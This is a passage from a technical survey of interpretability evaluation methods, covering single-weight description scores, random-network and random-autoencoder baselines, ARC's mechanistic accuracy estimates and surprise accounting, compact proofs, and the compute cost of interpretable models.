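They later became more pessimistic about the score itself. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made this seem less likely, especially in networks designed so that strong activations have a clear meaning.

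The score covered strong activations at one point in the network, and the design changed those same activations. A better score would also cover weak activations and use the values that the next layer receives. Researchers could also set to zero every activation that the descriptions don't explain and measure how much the loss rises. If it rises sharply, the network is relying on something that nobody has described. It also helps to keep at least one measure of interpretability out of the design process, to check whether the others improved for the wrong reason.

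### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim scored descriptions of single weights. Their score depends on the network's loss, so a description has to account for how the weight affects the predictions.

They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the network's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe those places. Each description is a short Python function that returns true or false for any token in a text. To test it, they measure the loss four times: with the original network, with the weight removed everywhere, with the weight restored only where the function returns true, and with the weight restored only where it returns false. Two numbers follow:

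recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where true − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where false − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75. Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410:

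| Description | Share of tokens | Loss, restored where true | Loss, restored where false | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word `import` or `from`" | 1% | 2.3401 | 2.3408 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A random 40% of tokens | 40% | 2.3406 | 2.3404 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Any token" | 100% | 2.3400 | 2.3410 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |

The last description would get a perfect score despite being uninformative, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude descriptions that cover more than half of all tokens. This also means that a random description should score at most about 0.5, well below the pass mark. But a vague description can still get a perfect score. If a weight matters only on `import`, a function that is true for `import` and for 45% of all other tokens has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The share of tokens a description covers is therefore worth reporting with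 its score.

They tested four models. One was a weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python. Two were the sparse and dense versions of a small story model from the Anthropic Fellows replication, and the last was the smallest Pythia model, which is dense. For each weight, the language model wrote 100 descriptions, and the researchers kept the best. They then tested it on new text, first on one sample and then on ten. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

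| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure is that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights each have a single short description that identifies what they are for. This range lies between the results for one new sample and for ten. The paper's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the results for one new sample. The strictest test gives the lowest percentages but the clearest difference between sparse and dense models.

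The extra samples matter because one of 100 descriptions will often fit a particular text by luck, as Pythia's fall from 12.0% to 0.4% shows. Removing a single weight from a dense model also usually changes the loss very little, which makes the score noisy. But the sparse models still scored higher when the researchers compared only weights with similar effects on the loss.

Whether a weight counts as interpretable also depends on the language of the descriptions. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string. The best function for it scored −0.98 when functions could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when they could also look back up to eight tokens. These functions can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person, so weights that depend on meaning may fail even if a human could describe them. Changing the language model that writes the functions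 shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a description identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also suggest training networks to have a higher share of interpretable weights. Experience with SoLU suggests that training for this share would make it a less reliable measure.

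### Random networks

A high description score could come from the text, the SAE or the test rather than from anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues checked this by scoring networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE.

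In many settings, random and trained networks scored about the same. Their fuzzing scores overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest the random versions did noticeably worse. To check that the test could give low scores, the researchers also gave a trained network a new random vector for every token it read, so that even two copies of the same word got different vectors. The scores fell to about chance.

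The likely reason is that a random network still turns each word, such as "serendipitous", into the same vector every time, and its random layers don't completely scramble that signal. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "serendipitous", and a language model can describe it correctly. But the description is about the text rather than any sophisticated computation in the network.

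Heap and colleagues found one measure that does separate the two kinds of network, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks it tended to stay lower. But entropy can't replace the description score, because the network that received random vectors had high entropy as well. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens, and nobody could describe them. A feature with high entropy *and* a good description is a better sign of learning than either alone.

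Heap and colleagues say explicitly that this result doesn't mean SAEs find nothing real in trained networks. They cite two studies in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones, one with one-layer transformers and one with chess games. The chess result may differ because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not tied to rare tokens in the way that many ideas in language are. One could argue that an SAE on a random network is working correctly, since such a network only responds to single words. That is a fair defence of SAEs, but not of the average description score as a measure of what a network has learned.

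### Random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, which means within about 37 degrees.
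- **Frozen encoder.** The random patterns that determine when features activate stay fixed, and only their thresholds and the decoder can change.

On a language model with 2 billion parameters, descriptions of the normal SAE's features scored 0.90, and the best restricted SAE scored about 0.87. The other measures, for one common type of SAE, were as follows:

| | Normal | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
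|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Recognising a concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't confirm that an SAE has found a network's real features. In a supporting test with artificial data, they mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones.

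The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison on the real language model is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The restricted SAE that did almost as well on descriptions has a soft-frozen decoder, but its encoder trains freely. A description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so this SAE could still learn what the score measures. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

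A soft-frozen direction isn't very random either, because training can move it a long way towards a real feature. If u is the starting direction and v is a true feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn 0.8u + 0.6v. This has a cosine of 0.8 with u, so it is allowed, and a cosine of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has essentially no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

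In 30 comparisons with three random seeds each, the normal SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, scored significantly higher on recognising concepts from one feature in 21, and scored significantly higher on editing facts in 20. The description scores came from a single run, so it is unknown whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 would appear again with a new seed.

Another defence is that SAE features are meaningful in groups even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and edit features one at a time, so having meaning only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They add that normal SAEs are only slightly better than restricted ones at recognising concepts from five features. But in the table, the lead over the best restricted SAE grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, so the defence isn't completely wrong.

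### Reporting a score with its baseline

Randomising the network tests whether a score reflects what the network has learned, and randomising the SAE tests the same for the SAE. A study that scores neurons or weights directly only needs to randomise the network.

The simplest way to report the result is to put three numbers side by side: the score, the score of the random version, and the score from guessing. The gap can also be expressed as a share of the possible improvement:

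(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The SAE that scored 0.90 achieved (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 80%, of the possible improvement over guessing. Compared with the restricted SAE, which scored 0.87, it achieved (0.90 − 0.87)/0.13, or 23%, of the possible improvement. The second figure is a fairer summary of what the unrestricted training added, but this measure is unstable when the baseline is close to 1, so it should not replace the raw scores.

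Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the restricted versions on the same data with the same settings and several seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail. The baseline should also be scored with the same describing model, judging model and kind of inactive passages, since changing any of these can shift a score by more than the gap itself. For example, the ParityTransformer's description score of 0.796 would be easier to judge next to an untrained copy's score.

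When the aim is to compare two networks, each needs its own baseline. Here are invented scores for a sparse and a dense model with equal loss:

| | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| With random weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.20 |

After training, the sparse model's parts are easier to describe by 0.05, but its lead was 0.20 with random weights, so training narrowed an advantage that already existed. Its neurons have few connections, so they may respond to only a few words whatever the weights are. The random version should keep the same weights at zero to show this effect. In this example, it would be wrong to say that sparse training taught the network clearer concepts. A harder test, with inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones, might even reverse the two models' ranking.

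## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the model's accuracy

A description score depends on which language models write and judge the descriptions. Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts a network's accuracy requires no judge. A researcher who understands how the network works should be able to calculate from its weights how often it is right, without running it on thousands of examples. Anyone can then check the answer against the network's measured accuracy.

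The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, calls such a calculation a *mechanistic estimate*. A bad one is easy to produce. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) gives the example of a network that has to choose between ten numbers, whose accuracy one could estimate at 10% without looking at any of its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways, by comparing their errors with those of random sampling and by measuring how much they leave to coincidence.

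### Random sampling as the baseline

The usual way to estimate accuracy is to run the network on N random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error of this estimate is

p(1 − p)/N

For a network with 95% accuracy, the variance of an accuracy estimate from 1,000 samples is 0.95 × 0.05/1,000, or 0.0000475. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.0069 or 0.7 percentage points. Suppose someone studies the weights and estimates the accuracy using as much compute as 1,000 runs of the network. If their estimate is typically off by 2 points, sampling would have been more accurate. With 100,000 samples the standard error falls to 0.07 points, so an explanation that uses that much compute has to be very precise to do better than sampling.

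ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a good enough explanation can always meet this standard. Let M(x) be 1 if the network is right on input x and 0 if it is wrong, so that its average E[M(x)] is the accuracy. Let G be the estimate, and let ε² = 1/N. According to the *matching sampling principle*, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own list of weights, that allows an algorithm to achieve

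(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The variance of M(x) is p(1 − p), so the right-hand side is the squared error of sampling.

The estimate also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a crude analysis suggests that it always outputs 0. An algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average output at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the explanation links the tested inputs to the rest. The estimate can rise to 1 only if someone explains why the network outputs 1 on the remaining inputs too.

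As stated so far, the principle allows an explanation that just contains the number 95%. ARC rules this out by requiring the explanation to give good answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions about the network. One question might be how accurate the network is when the first number in a sequence is 3, and another might be how accurate it is when the first number is 7. If there are enough possible questions, a short explanation can't list all the answers.

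A single estimate can also be close by luck, so ARC recommends averaging the squared error over networks trained with different random seeds or, to save compute, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some behaviour has no explanation. If a network's output depends on 1,024 cases that are effectively random, the only option is to check as many of them as the budget allows. A trained network should have much more structure than that, so ARC expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to beat it easily on trained networks.

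### Counting surprise in bits

The other test, *surprise accounting*, measures an explanation by how many coincidences it requires:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit. The first term counts the facts one must take from the network to form the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains after one accepts the explanation. A circuit's description length covers only the first term.

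ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit outputs true for all 256 possible input combinations. It has two halves of the same shape, joined by a final gate.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
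| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each row includes the facts from the rows above it. An OR gate is true on three-quarters of random inputs, so 256 true outputs now take 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The last row adds the fact that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. "A or not A" is always true, so the outputs then take 0 bits.

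The third row adds 15 facts about the circuit but lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so someone who stopped there would have explained almost nothing more than someone who noticed only the final gate.

ARC says a network is fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number is hard to determine for a trained network, but it is at most the number of bits needed to store the weights. Deciding which facts add one bit to the total surprise and which add nothing takes some judgement, so this test is less objective than squared error.

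### How far AlgZoo got

AlgZoo applies both tests to networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 4, 9, 6, 5, the right answer is the third position.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of hidden values, h:

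h ← ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

Here x is the new number, W_hi holds its weights, and W_hh determines how the old hidden values affect the new ones. After the last number, a third matrix turns h into one score per position. ARC has written about three sizes in detail:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | How well ARC understands it |
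|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Partly |

The ten-parameter network receives two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. In the hand-built version, one neuron ends up at the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other at the amount by which the first exceeds the second. For the sequence 3, 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, so the network picks the second position.

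The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. Here x₀ and x₁ are the inputs, and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is the one that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The mismatch slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, which should cause an error on about 1 input in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

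The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 to compare the coefficients in four regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. Training probably needed a similar amount of optimization to make the coefficients so nearly equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

For the 32-parameter model, checking every region one by one is already unsatisfactory with sequences of three numbers, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many regions together. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling.

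**432 parameters.** Here ARC looked for features. Five of the 16 neurons have few strong connections, and their approximate roles are clear. After the sequence 4, 9, 6, 5, they should hold the following:

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum, minus the latest number | 9 − 5 = 4 |
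| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-to-last number | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-to-last number | 6 − 5 = 1 |

Leaving out the 6 doesn't change the value, but leaving out the 9 lowers it from 4 to 1. So the 9 must be the largest number, and the second-largest must be 1 more than the latest number, which is 6. ARC built a network by hand that uses this method for all ten positions.

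ARC understood the network only up to this point. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built version. The hand-built version therefore proves that the trick works, but it doesn't prove that the trained network relies on it throughout. The small errors in each approximation also add up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and has posed it as a public challenge.

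Readers who tried the challenge have made some progress. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that accuracy rises to 100% when every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron severely harms performance. The second reader also worked out which neurons stay active at each step, which reduces much of the remaining calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication. These findings came partly from watching the network run. To estimate the accuracy mechanistically, someone would have to deduce them from the weights and then use them to arrive at 95.3%.

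### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

Wu and colleagues' method keeps a summary of how the activations in each layer are distributed, and never runs the network on an input. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Estimating it from 1,000 samples would give a standard error of 0.018. If a neuron in the next layer adds two such outputs with weights 2 and −1, its average input is 2 × 0.399 − 0.399, or 0.399. But that input no longer follows a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks statistics called cumulants, which start with averages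 and covariances and continue with corrections for the departure from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more compute and, in wide networks, gives a smaller error.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed depth, the advantage grows in proportion to the width, under some assumptions about the activation function and the required precision.

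The method does especially well on rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 5,695 inputs will usually contain no examples of it, and a single example would make the estimate about 18 times too high. The method used about as much compute as 5,695 runs, and its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. This matters for safety because catastrophic outputs may be rare.

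These factors are based on counts of arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. More importantly, the method assumes random weights. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and someone would have to specify which ones the algorithm should track.

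In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve these algorithms. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks with 32 layers, up from 8 in the warm-up, and total prizes of over $150,000. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score as the squared error multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, with a minimum share of 10%, so an entry can improve its score by using less compute or by being more accurate. The contest still uses networks with random weights, and AIcrowd calls the same problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

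### Compact proofs

None of these estimates guarantees anything about a particular network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Running the network on every possible input proves the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, so they measure the length of the proof as well as how close b is to the true accuracy. They approximate the length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute b.

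They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences was 99.92%. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 47, the 50 receives about 93% of the attention.

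Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a bound. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
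| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers one would still have to find by observation after accepting the explanation.

Each simplified sequence contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 is enough to show that the network is right on 10, 20, 50, 30. This follows from how attention averages its inputs, and it cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

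The third proof saves more work by assuming the worst about any number well below the maximum. The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of the network adds 5 points to the right answer on input A and none on input B, while another part does the reverse. The total is 5 on either input. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0, because it assumes input B for the first part and input A for the second. The better method gives 5 because it accounts for both parts receiving the same input.

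Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that a short proof of a good bound requires understanding. But the relationship is loose. One proof left about 4,000 dimensions unexplained but took roughly 4 million operations, twice as many as the third proof in the table, and guaranteed 67.5% accuracy. There is also some evidence that faithfulness matters. Several proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of each number, and at the same proof length, they gave tighter bounds for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

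*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test mechanistic explanations found by any method, because an explanation has to be both accurate and simple to give a tight bound from a short proof.

The main obstacle is noise. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it rules out the possibility that they all have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Deeper networks have more places for such errors to build up.

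ARC helped to fund this work but considers proofs too strict for large networks. It prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until somebody finds a connection, just as mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros but cannot prove it. An estimate of this kind for the same task came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Sampling 1,000 random sequences would also come close, with a standard error of about 0.09 points, but only a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy.

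### Accurate estimates that nobody can read

Predicting accuracy is a more objective test than most that researchers use on circuits and features. A vague description doesn't help calculate the accuracy, and an explanation that ignores half the network will usually give the wrong number. Sampling also gives this test a meaningful baseline, but the share of loss recovered has no such baseline.

But an explanation can give a good estimate without being something a person can follow. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network, possibly just as incomprehensible, and read by an algorithm rather than a person. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but ARC says in *AlgZoo* that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. It isn't the right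 word under the definition used here, which concerns what a *person* can work out. For example, the estimates for random networks beat sampling by a wide margin, even though those networks have learned nothing for anyone to understand.

A network with a poor score may still be understood in some useful ways. ARC knows what several neurons in the 432-parameter network do, and that knowledge might help someone predict a particular mistake, but it doesn't yet yield a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

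The evidence from trained networks is also limited to very small ones. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can easily measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems but cannot derive that rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Language models are also harder to explain because the methods that work on random networks start from a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for real text.

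For now, this kind of score is most useful for comparing small networks on tasks whose inputs follow a known rule. To compare a sparse network with a dense one of equal loss, a researcher could have the same people spend the same amount of time explaining each, with a fixed length limit that keeps the explanations short enough for another person to read. The score would be the squared error of the accuracy estimates from each explanation, divided by the squared error of sampling at the same compute. Without the length limit, the network with the less readable explanation could get the better score.

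## Measuring what interpretability costs in accuracy and compute

Researchers who compare an interpretable model with an ordinary one at equal loss have usually had to make the interpretable model larger, train it for longer, or weaken the ordinary one. Some papers call the more interpretable model's extra loss, data or compute a tax, and several recent ones argue that it is small or avoidable. Whether they are right depends on what they hold fixed and what they count as interpretable.

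### Drawing the frontier

To draw a capability-interpretability frontier, a researcher trains models with a range of settings, scores each one on validation loss and interpretability, and discards any model that another beats on both. The remaining models form the frontier. Here are invented results, with circuit size as the interpretability score:

| Model | Width | Loss | Edges per circuit | Training compute |
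|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narrow | 2.0 | 800 | 1 |
| B | Narrow | 2.1 | 200 | 1 |
| C | Narrow | 2.3 | 60 | 1 |
| D | Narrow | 2.4 | 90 | 1 |
| E | Wide | 1.9 | 400 | 4 |
| F | Wide | 2.0 | 100 | 4 |
| G | Wide | 2.2 | 30 | 4 |

Model D is not on the frontier because C has a lower loss and smaller circuits. A, B and C form the frontier for narrow models. Moving from A to B shrinks the circuits to a quarter of their size but raises the loss by 0.1. The wide models form a better frontier. F has the same loss as A with an eighth of the edges, which no narrow model in the table achieves.

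Changing a setting, such as the number of nonzero weights, is enough to move along a frontier, but shifting the frontier itself requires a better method or more resources. The wide models used four times the compute (last column), and training A with that much might also have brought its loss below 2.0.

A frontier covers only the models somebody has trained, so a better training method could show that interpretability requires giving up less than the frontier suggests. The frontier also depends on the interpretability score, so the same seven models could form a different one if the researcher scored descriptions of their neurons instead of counting edges.

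### Fixed size, fixed compute and fixed loss

Researchers can state the cost in three ways:

- **At fixed size**, it is the extra loss of an interpretable model with the same number of parameters.
- **At fixed compute**, it is the extra loss when both models have the same training budget.
- **At fixed loss**, it is the extra compute or data the interpretable model needs to catch up.

Replacing A with F doesn't increase the loss, but it quadruples the compute. The claim that there is no trade-off can therefore be true for loss and false for compute. The extra compute might not matter to someone with plenty to spare, but it would to someone with a fixed amount.

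Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve for ordinary next-token models in which the lowest loss achievable with compute C is proportional to C^(−0.060). Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or 0.87. This makes it possible to convert a cost at fixed loss into a cost at fixed compute:

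| Extra compute needed for the same loss | Extra loss with the same compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 15% |
| 100 times | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 51% |

These figures are rough, because the curve comes from small models and ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove. Even so, "within 5% of the ordinary model's loss" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because closing a 5% gap on this curve takes more than twice the compute. The ParityTransformer needs 8 to 14 times the compute to reach equal loss, which would correspond to a loss 13% to 17% higher at equal compute.

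Training and inference compute also need separate figures. A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time somebody uses it, so a method that doubles only training compute may use much less compute overall than one that doubles both.

### The older dispute

Statisticians disagreed about whether accuracy and interpretability conflict long before large language models existed. Breiman thought they did. His grades for decision trees and random forests reflected results on ordinary prediction datasets, where a forest is usually more accurate than a single tree.

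Rudin has argued since 2019 that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Her evidence is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or number of previous arrests. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. People have already found many of the useful features when they make such a table, but a network has to learn them from pixels or tokens, so her examples from tables don't show that a short list of rules could replace a language model. Madsen and colleagues cite Rudin among the sources of the concern that interpretability necessarily reduces capability, although she is one of that view's best-known critics.

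*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, gives a mathematical reason for Rudin's optimism. If simple models are spread throughout a larger class, so that every complex model is close to a simple one, then a big enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Similarly, if everywhere in a country is within 10 km of a hospital, any region of it that contains a circle of radius 10 km must contain a hospital. The argument is most useful for noisy data, on which many different models often perform about equally well. It doesn't show that a large Rashomon set of transformers contains one that a person could understand, because nobody has shown that understandable transformers are spread in this way.

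Bertsimas and colleagues propose measuring the conflict on each dataset instead of assuming an answer. They find the lowest error at a given level of interpretability:

minimise c(m) over all m in M, subject to 𝓛(m) ≤ ℓ

Each model m in a class M has an error c(m) and a measure 𝓛(m) of how hard it is to interpret. The *price of interpretability* is how much the lowest error rises as ℓ, the limit on 𝓛(m), gets stricter.

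One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, rescaled to a common range. Height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. If 𝓛 counts the coefficients in the formula, their figures imply the following frontier:

| Coefficients allowed | Best formula for age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same prediction for every child | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.27 × height | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 |

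Removing the second coefficient increases the squared error by 0.17. This negative coefficient compares children of the same height, but the longer formula seems to suggest that heavier children are younger in general. Some people would gladly accept the larger error to avoid that confusion.

The accuracy given up for interpretability also depends on how one defines 𝓛. As with Bertsimas and colleagues' two iris trees, the intermediate steps matter, because people read a formula one coefficient at a time. Reading the height coefficient of the longer formula first gives an error of 1.13 at that point, while starting with weight gives an error of 4.74, which is worse than having no formula. A definition that penalises bad intermediate steps would therefore rank reading height first as more interpretable, and might even rank a longer explanation above a shorter one if its start is more accurate.

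The formula works for any data and any class of models with a measurable 𝓛, but it doesn't predict whether interpretability will require a large tradeoff. The tradeoff could be small for a table of criminal records and very large for text.

### The price of weight sparsity

For language models, Gao and colleagues plotted the frontier between validation loss and average circuit size. Setting more weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the models wider with the same number of layers improved the whole frontier. When they widened a model without changing its number of nonzero weights, both loss and circuit size fell.

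Width helps because a wider model can do anything a narrower one can by leaving its extra neurons unused. With the same number of connections, it also has more ways to arrange them and fewer per neuron on average.

But the extra width usually takes more compute. Doubling it roughly quadruples the number of entries in most weight matrices, even if nearly all the new ones are zero. Standard hardware multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so a zero usually takes as much time as any other value. Gao and colleagues also computed updates for every weight during training, including the zeros. Their wider models are better than narrower ones with the same number of nonzero weights, but this doesn't show that they are better than narrower ones given the same compute.

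Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, for both training and inference. Better engineering could remove some of this waste. Many neurons go dead during training, the search over which weights to keep is inefficient, and software that skips zeros could save time. One of the researchers later called the estimate pessimistic because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. Even so, they think that networks with scattered nonzero weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

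They still hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. If a sparse model still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one, matching GPT-3 would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. They also suggest explaining an existing model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those where it might deceive someone. This would take less compute because less of the model would need to be understood.

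### Guide Labs' concept module

Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and colleagues work, reports a much lower cost for a different kind of interpretability. Its researchers labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with a library of 33,732 concepts, which range from broad topics such as sports to fine-grained technical ones. They then added a *concept module* between a model's last transformer layer and the final layer that produces the logits. The module splits the vector h from the last transformer layer into three parts:

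h = k̂ + û + ε

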